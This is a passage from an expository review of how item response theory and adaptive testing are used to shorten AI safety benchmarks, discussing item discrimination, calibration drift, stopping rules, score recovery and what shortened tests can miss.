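In the last three benchmarks, most items separate models weakly and a few separate them very sharply. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the items differ even more in information. The items in SimpleSafetyTests are much more alike. Some of the variation could be estimation error, especially in the two benchmarks with only 29 models, where a few lucky responses can change an item's discrimination considerably. But AIR-Bench has a similar figure with 82 models, so small samples probably don't explain all of the variation.

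Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models and different benchmarks. They collected one response to each of 5,255 items from up to 192 models, with sampling randomness set to zero, and scored each benchmark with its own prescribed judge. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and the others test over-refusal, truthfulness and the handling of health questions. They gave each benchmark its own scale, and their later analysis confirmed that a single scale would not fit all eight.

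Neither paper describes removing near-duplicates or checking residual correlations before using the item parameters. This matters most for AdvBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included all 520 of its prompts, although other researchers had reduced them to 58 distinct behaviours. Some of its items may appear discriminating because the set contains near-duplicates of them.

#### Items that nearly every model passes

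An item that every model passes or every model fails has no usable estimate of difficulty, because the fit keeps improving as *b* moves towards minus infinity in the first case and plus infinity in the second. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped these unanimous items because they cannot distinguish the models, which also avoids this problem. When Spagliardi and colleagues chose short lists of items, they discarded those whose responses had a variance of 0.01 or less. With 77 models, one failure gives a variance of 0.013, so this rule also removes only unanimous items.

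Li, Tang and colleagues used a stricter rule, discarding items that more than 95% of models answered correctly. On a safety benchmark, this rule could remove the prompts that matter most for finding failures. It would probably also remove most of the Anthropic Red Team items, since 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of those items.

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT can still distinguish such models. On Anthropic Red Team, the abilities of those 67 models range from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models that score 0.957 and 0.999 on the 1,000 items, with 43 unsafe responses and one respectively, can be almost five units apart. But at the top of the scale, small differences in score become large differences in ability, and the items give little information. For a model at θ = 6, an item with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 has a Fisher information of only 0.0025. A thousand such items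 would give about as much information as ten items whose difficulty matched the model's ability. The order of the safest models therefore depends on a few unsafe responses, and harder prompts would do more to separate them than a better formula.

#### Do items really differ in discrimination?

A simpler version of IRT, the Rasch or one-parameter model, gives every item the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared how well the two versions fit using a likelihood-ratio test and rejected the simpler one on all eight benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold.

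Unlike the likelihood-ratio test, BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily, favoured equal discrimination on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, as the 2PL adds between 200 and 1,318 parameters with only about 170 models to estimate them. The same imbalance also weakens the likelihood-ratio test, because its usual p-values assume many more test-takers (here, models) than parameters.

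They also tried a version that gives even very unsafe models some chance of passing an item. This version clearly improved the fit only on HarmBench, possibly because the judge there was lenient on some items.

Checking whether the differences reappear in other models gives better evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and calculated how much of that discrimination remained in the second.

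| Benchmark | Retained, ordinary fit | Retained, regularised fit |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

With fewer than 100 models in each half, an item can divide them perfectly by chance. The fit then keeps improving as the discrimination *a* grows, so the program reports a huge value that does not replicate on other models. Regularisation prevents this by adding a prior, an initial assumption that makes extreme values less plausible unless the data strongly support them.

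A strong enough prior could achieve perfect retention by forcing every item to the same value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their prior left most estimates unchanged, which suggests that the remaining differences are largely real. But the top items lose a quarter to a third of their discrimination in new models. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, these items may provide only about half the information estimated in calibration. This test also would not expose inflation from duplicates, since both halves of the models answered the same repeated prompts.

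The priors in both studies also rule out negative discrimination. If safer models failed an item more often than less safe ones, the item would therefore look nearly uninformative under the 2PL. Such an item is worth checking before discarding, because its scoring rule may be faulty or it may reveal a weakness that the other items miss.

### Why item parameters depend on the models tested

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination describe an item relative to a particular group of models, not the item alone. This is partly because each group's scale is centered on its own average. An item that half the tested models pass has a difficulty of about 0. If a newer group is two units safer on average, the same item has a difficulty of −2 on that group's scale. With *a* = 2, its information for an average model falls from 1 to 0.07, which makes it almost useless for ranking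 typical models in the newer group.

If some models appear in both groups, the evaluator can easily correct a shift like this by using those models to align the two scales. Changes in which items are relatively difficult are harder to correct. Under the 2PL, a model with higher ability must have a higher chance of passing every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examines a method that relaxes this requirement by placing models and items on a shared map, where the distance between a model and an item affects the chance of passing.

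Such interactions are likely in safety tests. A developer may train on a published prompt and make it easy only for its own models. The small models that Chang and colleagues trained failed on somewhat different jailbreaks just because their pretraining had used different random seeds. An item's discrimination therefore depends on which developers and model families the calibration includes. It also depends on the judge, since changing the scoring rule creates a new item even when the prompt is the same.

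Researchers can test for these changes directly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for items that are unusually hard or easy in one language compared with English, after allowing for the models' overall ability. It aligns the scales using the items whose ranks vary least between languages, then compares the difficulty of the rest. The same procedure could identify safety prompts that have become easier for one developer's models than those models' overall safety would predict.

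Li, Tang and colleagues tested how well a calibration carries over to other models on ARC, a set of science questions. They gave short adaptive tests built from the calibrated items to models outside the calibration group, then predicted each model's score on the full benchmark. The average error was 3.2 percentage points for randomly selected models, and 4.4 points both for an entire model family left out of the calibration and for models released after those in the calibration.

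They also compared ability estimates from the short test with those from all the items. The average difference was 0.084 for randomly chosen models, 0.091 for the excluded family and 0.126 for the later models. This comparison is a weaker check, because both estimates use the same item parameters and could be wrong in the same way.

The results suggest that a calibration loses accuracy gradually, at least on science questions. Calibrations for safety prompts may lose accuracy faster, because developers train models to refuse such requests. An evaluator can check an old calibration by running some of its items on new models and comparing the pass rates with the predictions.

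## How few prompts are enough to score or rank a model?

On five of six safety benchmarks that researchers have shortened, 6 to 78 well-chosen prompts ranked ten models in nearly the same order as the full test. Random prompts often do as well once the test has a few dozen, though some benchmarks need a few hundred. A short test can rank models well but estimate their failure rates badly, or the reverse.

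An evaluator can use the same static subset for every model or run an adaptive test, which picks each item based on the model's responses so far. Both methods need item parameters or a response matrix from models already run on the full benchmark.

### One short list for every model

The simplest static rule that Spagliardi and colleagues tried is total information. The evaluator adds up each item's Fisher information over all the calibration models and keeps the items with the highest totals.

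This can produce a list that measures only one part of the scale. Suppose the two calibration models are an unsafe one at θ = −1.5 and a safe one at θ = 1.5. Items 1 and 2 have discrimination 2 and difficulty −1.5, and item 3 has discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 1.5. The total information is 1.01 each for items 1 and 2 and 0.59 for item 3, so a two-item list contains items 1 and 2, which provide almost no information about the safe model.

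A greedy rule avoids this. It builds the list one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors:

$$\sum_m \text{SE}(\theta_m) = \sum_m \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta_m)}}$$

In the example it takes item 3 first and then item 1.

| Items on the list | Standard error, unsafe model | Standard error, safe model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (total information) | 0.71 | 7.12 | 7.83 |
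| 1 and 3 (greedy) | 0.99 | 1.32 | 2.31 |

Both rules rely on local independence, so they overrate copies.

Clustering deals with copies more directly. The evaluator groups items with the same pass/fail results across models, runs one item from each group, and counts its result once for every item in the group. In the invented table of six items and four models, the forged doctor's note and the threatening letter had identical columns. Running only the note and counting it twice gives every model the same failure rate as running all six prompts. But columns can match by chance when few models have been tested.

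### A different test for each model

Adaptive testing comes from education, where a computer gives harder questions to students who answer well. For language models it works like this:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the average for the calibration models.
2. Choose the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
3. Run the item and score the response.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the responses so far.
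5. Stop if the test has reached its limit or the estimate is precise enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, starts its test with a random item instead of the most informative one.

For step 4, Spagliardi and colleagues look for the most probable ability, assuming beforehand that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is the value of θ that satisfies

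$$\theta = \sum_j a_j\,(x_j - P_j(\theta))$$

where $x_j$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. A pass on an item raises the estimate by more if the model had seemed likely to fail it. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{1+\sum_j I_j(\theta)}$.

Suppose a bank holds five invented items. Four have a discrimination of 2 and difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the fifth has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5. One model's test might go as follows:

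| Step | Difficulty of chosen item | Its Fisher information | Response | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | safe | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | unsafe | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | safe | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.21 | unsafe | 0.55 | 0.55 |

After the first response, 0.52 is the solution because a model with that ability has a 74% chance of passing the item, and 2 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.52. If the model had failed instead, the estimate would have been −0.52 and the next item would have had a difficulty of −1. Two models can therefore take mostly different tests.

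The fourth response hardly changes the ability estimate because the model was already very likely to fail that item. The only other item available had an even more predictable result, since the model was almost sure to pass it. Once an adaptive test has used the items near a model's ability, the remaining items add little information.

The target standard error also sets a minimum test length. An item with a discrimination of 2 adds at most 1 to the total information, so reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes at least 24 such items. If the items have a discrimination of 1, it takes at least 96.

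### When to stop

Spagliardi and colleagues fix the number of items in advance. Li and colleagues set a minimum and maximum number of items for their adaptive tests of knowledge and reasoning, and end a test within that range once the standard error falls below a threshold.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tests one model at many points during its training and stops each test when the standard error is smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took around 20 items early in training and over 80 midway, so a fixed length would have either wasted items early on or been too imprecise midway.

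Pilditch's method for cutting repeated runs needs no calibration. It stops when the score's credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide. In the nine validation runs, stopping early changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The savings were larger for scores near 0% or 100%.

Stopping early is risky when the event of interest is rare, so Pilditch's program treats the interval as five times wider when the measured score is below 1%. The lowest score in the validation runs was about 5%, so they did not trigger this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately. The safeguard applies only to low scores, so it would not apply to a model that is safe 99.5% of the time if the evaluator scores safe responses as 1. Scoring unsafe responses as 1 instead would trigger it.

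### From an ability estimate to a failure rate

The share of items that a model fails in an adaptive test does not estimate its failure rate. The test is designed to select items that the model has about an even chance of passing, so safe and unsafe models can both fail around half of them, as the model in the example did (two of four).

To estimate the full score, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, combine the responses that the evaluator has seen with predictions for the items that the model has not taken:

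$$\text{estimated score} = \frac{\text{observed passes} + \text{sum of predicted chances of passing the unused items}}{\text{number of items in the benchmark}}$$

Suppose the bank in the example contained 100 items instead of five, and all 96 unused items had a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of −1. A model with an ability of 0.55 has a 95.7% chance of passing each of them. Its estimated score is (2 + 96 × 0.957)/100, or about 94%, which means a failure rate of 6%. But the ability estimate has a standard error of 0.55, and raising or lowering the estimate by that much changes the failure rate to about 3% or 13%. A short test can rank a model fairly well and still leave its failure rate uncertain by a factor of four.

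The predictions also depend on the fitted curves being right for items that nobody has run on this model. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the estimate gets worse if the curves are wrong.

### Shortened tests of ability

Researchers developed these methods on tests of knowledge and reasoning, mainly to save money. Maia Polo and colleagues cite a cost of over $10,000 to run one model on HELM, a large suite of tests. They chose 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000, and estimated the full scores of newly released models with an average error of 1.9 percentage points. They chose the questions by clustering, and found that clustering by item response theory (IRT) parameters was more robust than clustering by the raw pattern of passes and failures.

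*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used data on over 5,000 models, compared with 395 for *tinyBenchmarks*. It reduced six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858 and still reconstructed each benchmark's score with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points.

Kipnis and colleagues also drew 10,000 random subsets of each benchmark. Their selection method beat the best of these, but the random subsets did surprisingly well, with median errors below three percentage points even at 200 items or fewer. They conclude that few items are useless, but that items overlap in the information they provide, so adding more soon contributes little. For a medium-sized test, they suggest that an evaluator can simply draw random subsets and keep one that predicts the full score well on other models.

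*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* then added adaptive testing. It measures how well a model's result on one benchmark predicts its rank on another benchmark that tests the same skill. The table shows the average distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

| Items | Random items, raw score | Random items, ability estimate | Adaptive items, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
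| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With ten items, adaptive testing halved the error, but more than half of that improvement came from replacing the raw score with an ability estimate. With 500 items, adaptive testing made little difference. The study followed models through training, from near-random guessing to competence. Such a wide range of ability favours adaptive tests because no fixed list of items suits every level.

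Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. A 100-question adaptive test drawn from MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random one, because mislabelled questions tend to be poor at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. Adaptive selection should likewise help evaluators avoid red-teaming items with a bad scoring rule.

### Removing redundant items before choosing

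*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the texts of the items before selecting a subset, which none of these three methods does. It measures textual redundancy by the similarity of two items' embeddings, and behavioural redundancy, which it calls ranking redundancy, by the correlation between the items' results across many models. For a whole benchmark, it averages each measure over the pairs of items.

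They report high values of both on widely used benchmarks, but their illustration uses only ten random items from each, too few to show how common close pairs are. The average correlation is also ambiguous, because results correlate whenever better models pass more of the items.

Wang and colleagues give examples that show how the two measures differ. Two mathematics problems about the sizes of three lockers have nearly identical wording. Two others, one about gold and silver coins and one about marks in a history test, have different stories, but models get similar results on them. Wang and colleagues describe the locker problems as equivalent, but one gives the largest locker's size and asks for the smallest, and the other does the reverse, so a model could solve one and not the other.

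Their filter goes through the items in order and removes any that exceeds either threshold when compared with an earlier item. According to their formula, the earlier items include those already removed. Of the three birthday-present requests in the earlier example, the filter would therefore keep only A, even though A and C do not match.

After filtering, a genetic algorithm searches for a good subset. It starts with random subsets, keeps those that best predict the models' full scores, combines and alters them, and repeats. The table gives the prediction error in percentage points.

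| Benchmark | Items kept | Random | *metabench* method | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 50 | 3.69 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| GSM8K | 200 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 50 | 2.57 | 2.43 | 2.26 |
| HellaSwag | 200 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| HellaSwag | 500 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The improvement is large on GSM8K, but 500 items are a large part of that benchmark, which has only about a thousand. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 items, the gain at 50 or 200 items is small. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, filtering reduced the error less as the subsets grew.

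The paper also reports that with 400 HellaSwag items, every model stayed within 5% of its true ranking position, or 50 places on a leaderboard of 1,000 models. The abstract says that 50 items keep 95% of models within 5%, but the detailed results show 74% within 5% and 95% within 10%. The figures were similar on GSM8K (77% and 96%) and ARC (79% and 95%).

### Ranking models on six safety benchmarks

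Spagliardi and colleagues applied these methods to safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and compared the ten models' order on a short test with their order on the full benchmark. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 splits.

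The table shows the shortest adaptive test found to have an average correlation of at least 0.90, and how other methods did with the same number of items.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in short test | Adaptive | Greedy static list | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
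| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology questions) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing clearly beats random selection on three benchmarks at these lengths and has a smaller lead on WMDP. The static list is usually close behind and has a practical advantage, since every model gets the same test. Total information did much worse than the greedy rule on Anthropic Red Team, with a correlation of 0.68, perhaps because its items covered too little of the scale.

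The AIR-Bench result is a 99.9% reduction in items, but the exact figure is uncertain. An earlier abstract by Spagliardi and colleagues gave 99.7% for adaptive testing and 99.0% for a static list, which would leave about 17 and 57 items respectively.

On SafetyBench, about 556 random items were enough to reach 0.90, while the adaptive test did not reach it with 3,000. Only 29 models had results on this benchmark, which left 19 for calibration, and the adaptive test probably fell short because it picked many items that looked highly discriminating by chance. Coverage also seems to matter, since a version of the greedy rule that takes items in turn from four difficulty bands reached 0.91 at 3,000 items, compared with 0.82 without the bands. The IRT methods still did better on very short tests, reaching about 0.71 against 0.46 with 19 items.

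The savings also leave out the responses needed for calibration. Running 77 models on all 400 HarmBench items takes 30,800 responses, and a 17-item test then saves 383 responses for each new model. An evaluator who had to collect all the calibration responses would need to test about 80 new models to make up for them. Spagliardi and colleagues avoided much of this work by using public results, and they recommend IRT mainly for benchmarks that evaluators will run many times.

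### What a correlation of 0.90 means with ten models

A rank correlation of 0.90 sounds almost perfect, but with ten models it allows a good deal of disorder. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, then for ten models

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{10\,(10^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{165}$$

Suppose a short test of ten models swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every model is in the wrong place, yet the rank correlation is 0.94 because the squared rank differences sum to only 10. If the test swaps only the models in first and fourth place, the correlation is 0.89, although a buyer who wanted the safest model would pick the wrong one.

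The correlation from any one set of ten models is also imprecise. For a correlation of 0.90, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 0.98. Averaging over many splits reduces this noise, but the splits reuse the same 29 to 82 models, so they are not independent tests. The difference between 0.90 for adaptive testing and 0.92 for random items on HarmBench is probably too small to be meaningful.

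The result also depends on which models are compared. Ten models from a public leaderboard usually include some very safe and some very unsafe ones, which are easy to rank. A developer comparing five versions of one model has a harder task, and a correlation measured on varied models doesn't show how well a short test would rank those versions.

### Recovering scores on eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured how closely a short test recovers the full score. They calibrated on three quarters of their models and tested on the rest, using 20 random splits. They fitted a curve to the calibration models' results to estimate full scores from short-test scores. They did the same for random subsets, so the short tests being compared differ only in how their items were chosen.

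They made three static tests of 25 items each, one for each broad tendency they found in the eight benchmarks. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many random items would have given the same error, assuming that random error halves when the number of items quadruples. The GSM8K results above nearly follow this pattern, with the error falling from 3.69 at 50 items to 1.95 at 200.

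| Tendency | Error, 25 chosen items | Error, 25 random items | Rank correlation, chosen and random | Random items needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 and 0.90 | about 44 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 and 0.67 | about 34 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 and 0.87 | about 27 |

The chosen items are better in every case, though only negligibly for contextual harm. The errors are also large for a safety decision. A typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1 could make a failure rate of 5% look like almost 0% or almost 10%. The error may be smaller for very safe models, whose scores vary less.

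Adaptive testing did best with very short tests. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard (a test of over-refusal), about ten adaptive items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones and ranked the models with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Ten items are 1% to 3% of these benchmarks, which is why the paper claims that adaptive testing cuts costs by 97% to 99%.

Most of that saving comes from shortening the test, not from choosing items adaptively. By the same rough calculation, ten adaptive items are equivalent to 15 to 23 random ones. Running 23 random items instead of all 296 HarmBench items in this study would still cut the number of items by 92%.

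Adaptive testing's advantage over random sampling shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items. By 50 items, random sampling recovered the score at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing kept its advantage longer on a combined score for all eight, where about 55 random items were needed to match 25 adaptive ones. Beyond 100 items, the two methods were about equal.

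In a post about the paper, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their efficiency results agree with those of Spagliardi and colleagues. The general pattern does agree, but the agreement is less clear on HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found no advantage for adaptive testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on more models and restrained extreme discrimination estimates, which may have helped. They also used fewer HarmBench items and looked mainly at score error, so the results are not directly comparable.

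### Why random sampling catches up

One reason is that benchmarks contain a limited number of highly informative items. An adaptive test uses these first and then has only less informative ones left, as in the fourth step of the worked example. A longer random test includes more of the highly informative items by chance. Spagliardi and colleagues give this explanation for AIR-Bench, where random sampling nearly caught up at around 50 items. Random sampling had still not caught up at 260 items on Anthropic Red Team or at 234 on WMDP.

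Random sampling also has an advantage because these studies judge a short test by how well it reproduces the full benchmark's score. The score on a random subset is an unbiased estimate of that score, and its error falls to zero as the subset grows to include the whole benchmark. An ability estimate weights items by their discrimination, so it can rank models slightly differently from the raw score even after every item has been run. The two rankings correlated at between 0.97 and 1.00 in Spagliardi and colleagues' data. This leaves little room for improvement in a long adaptive test, and any error in the item parameters reduces it further.

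A raw score is not necessarily a better measure of safety than an ability estimate, since it counts repeated and faulty items in full. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses results on a different benchmark as the target, rather than the raw score. The ability estimate predicted those results better than the raw score did, even when items were chosen at random. Spagliardi and colleagues used the raw score on AIR-Bench as the target and found almost no such improvement. They chose not to predict results on other benchmarks because safety benchmarks measure different kinds of harm.

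### Good scores and good ranks

A test can estimate models' scores accurately but rank the models badly if their scores are close together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, of the three static tests, the truthfulness test had the smallest error but also the lowest rank correlation, while the contextual harm test had the largest error and a higher correlation. If ten models have failure rates between 1% and 3%, an error of one percentage point may be acceptable for each score but can completely reorder the ranking.

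A short test can also rank models well when its score estimates are poor. One that overstated every model's failure rate by ten percentage points would still rank the models perfectly. By 50 items, adaptive tests had lost their advantage in recovering scores on most of the eight benchmarks, but they still ranked models with a correlation of at least 0.90 on seven of them. On the combined score, it took 55 random items to match the score error of 25 adaptive ones, and 75 to 100 to rank models as well.

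An evaluator who needs one model's failure rate is therefore usually better off with a random sample of distinct requests. It needs no calibration, and its margin of error is easy to calculate. If the failure rate is low, the sample has to be larger than these short tests. With 50 independent prompts and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%. Adaptive testing makes more sense for someone who ranks many models on the same benchmark and already has item parameters from similar models.

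## What can a shortened test miss?

A shortened test can miss a whole category of harm that the full benchmark covers, and it can misjudge models unlike those used to build it. It also inherits the full benchmark's gaps, because researchers design it to reproduce that benchmark's results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a benchmark with fewer items doesn't show that the shorter test predicts safety in real use, or that the same items will stay informative for future models. The same limit applies to the work of Spagliardi and colleagues, who also compare each short test only with its full benchmark. They tested only single prompts, not longer tasks in which a model acts on a computer, and they don't present their results as a definitive assessment of safety benchmarking.

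### New models that are better than the old ones

Methods that learn from past models can make large errors on stronger ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a full score from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. One test used a random three quarters of the models to estimate the scores of the rest. The other used the weaker half to estimate the scores of the top 30%, much as a developer might when a new model beats all earlier ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

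| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| IRT predictions | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| IRT combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random average with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from the older models how much weight to give each item. It works well on similar models, but on stronger ones its error is about three times that of a plain average. Adding items hardly reduces the error, which is still 11.1 points with 200 items. This is probably because the method limits the size of the weights, which pulls its estimates towards the older models' scores.

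The IRT methods no longer beat random sampling, but their accuracy does not fall drastically. This is the more relevant result for the safety studies, which also rely on IRT. The test is harsher than most real uses, because an evaluator would normally calibrate on the best existing models too. In the ARC study described earlier, the error rose by just over one point for models released after those used for calibration.

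A shortened test can also be less accurate for a new model that is different from older models but no stronger. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each new model's passes and failures matched those of older models, beyond what chance would produce. Two models that each pass 90% of items would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. For almost every method except plain random sampling, the error tended to be larger for less similar models.

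Their remedy, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), starts with the pass rate on *n* random items and corrects it for an unusually easy or hard sample. A regression predicts the new model's result on each of the benchmark's *N* items from the older models' results on that item. Then

$$\text{estimate} = \text{observed pass rate} + \frac{N-n}{N}\,(\text{predicted rate, unused items} - \text{predicted rate, used items})$$

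Suppose a model passes 90% of 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000, and the regression predicts 88% on those items and 92% on the others. The sample seems to have been harder than the rest, so the estimate for the full benchmark rises to 90% + 0.95 × 4 points, or 93.8%. If every prediction were ten points too low, the gap between the two predicted averages would still be 4 points and the estimate would not change.

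AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were stronger, but the gain was modest and almost vanished with 200 items. The method also needs randomly chosen items, so an evaluator cannot apply it directly to an adaptive test.

Zhang and colleagues add that plain random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items. Their averages support this for stronger models but contradict it for similar ones, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points and the best method gave 2.7 with 50.

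Two replies from 2026 disagree about how much the choice of items matters. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose items whose results reveal a lot about the full score and little about one another. They then predict the full score with a regression that includes pairs of items as well as single ones. When fitted to results from 30 models, this method beat the random-sampling regressions that Zhang and colleagues proposed. But it still learns to predict scores from past models' results, which is the step that failed on stronger models.

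Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, tested transfer to newer models, other model families and models with higher or lower scores. Methods that learn from past results did worse than random sampling in every case. This may be partly because each method had only five models to learn from in the main experiments, which is very few for item response theory (IRT).

BestRand, the paper's own method, protects against an unlucky random draw. It draws a pool of items four times as large as the planned test and runs five existing models on it. It then draws 128 random subsets of the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. Across the transfer tests, this reduced the average error by 13%, from 1.95 to 1.69 points. The paper's figure of 21.8% comes from a comparison that includes weaker methods.

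An evaluator who keeps using an IRT test should recalibrate it regularly by running the full benchmark on some new models. To check whether recalibration is due, they can give each new model a few dozen random items alongside the short test. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the old item parameters probably no longer fit.

### Models that are almost equally good

Close competitors are harder to rank than a varied group of models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured this on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with results from 366 models on one and 470 on the others. For each short test, they found how far apart two models' full scores had to be for the test to rank the better model first at least 80% of the time.

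With ten items from MMLU, that gap was 20 points for random sampling, 12.5 for the *tinyBenchmarks* method and 3 for Anchor Points, the best method. Anchor Points groups items by how confident past models were in their answers. Evaluators usually can't see those confidence levels for closed models, so Spagliardi and colleagues had to adapt the method to use only passes and failures. With about 250 items, random sampling was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and all the methods could separate models two points apart.

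Yauney and colleagues also compared 32 models of the same size. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least five points to rank two models reliably, but 51% of the pairs were no more than five points apart. Even with 1,000 items, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods to rank reliably.

Safety scores can be even closer together. If two models have failure rates of 1% and 3% and their failures are independent, there is a 36% chance that both will pass every item on a random 25-item test. Yauney and colleagues recommend choosing the test's length based on how small a difference matters.

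### Rare and severe failures

Both safety studies drop items that every existing model passes. If a new model fails one of those items, the shortened test may miss the regression.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 20 in each of 50 harm categories. Every older model passes all 20 blackmail items, so the evaluator drops those items before choosing the ten most informative ones for a shortened test. Model A passes all 1,000 items, while model B fails the 20 blackmail items and passes everything else. Both models pass all ten items on the shortened test and tie. A longer test built this way would also miss the difference, but a random test would have a chance of including one of the items model B fails.

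| Test | Chance of missing model B's failure |
|---|---|
| Informative items, any number | 100% |
| 10 random items | 82% |
| 50 random items | 35% |
| 100 random items | 12% |
| 50 items, one from each category | 0% |

The full benchmark would give model B a score of 98%, which also looks reassuring unless someone checks the results by category.

Such regressions can matter even if they are rare. If 77 models have all passed an item, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another model of the same kind will fail it is about 4%. If the true chance is 1%, a new model would fail an average of one in 100 such items. The bound may be far too low for a model whose developer has changed its safety training.

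The short tests also don't measure severity. Spagliardi and colleagues treated only the judge's top grade as safe, so a slightly inappropriate answer counted the same as a dangerous one. They acknowledge this loss and suggest IRT models that can use several grades. That would help measure severity, but an item that every model passes with the top grade would still look useless.

A simpler remedy is to test every model on a fixed set of severe items. The evaluator should choose these items by how much harm a failure could cause, regardless of how well they distinguish between models, and report the results separately from the ranking. Adding a hundred such items would cancel much of the reduction in test length for HarmBench but very little of the reduction for AIR-Bench, which is over ten times as long.

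### Results for each category

A short test can recover the total score without recovering the results for each category. AIR-Bench has 314 risk categories, so the six-item adaptive test that ranked models well on it can cover at most six. A model can do unusually well in one category and badly in another without either result showing in the total.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw this kind of loss when they pooled benchmarks. Model rankings from their 25-item truthfulness test had a correlation of 0.73 with rankings on TruthfulQA, one of the test's two source benchmarks. When they spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks, the correlation for TruthfulQA fell to 0.60.

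Spagliardi and colleagues recognise that safety may not be a single trait. For example, a model might resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection. They propose IRT models that estimate several abilities for each language model. These could represent such differences, but they have more parameters to estimate from the same limited number of language models.

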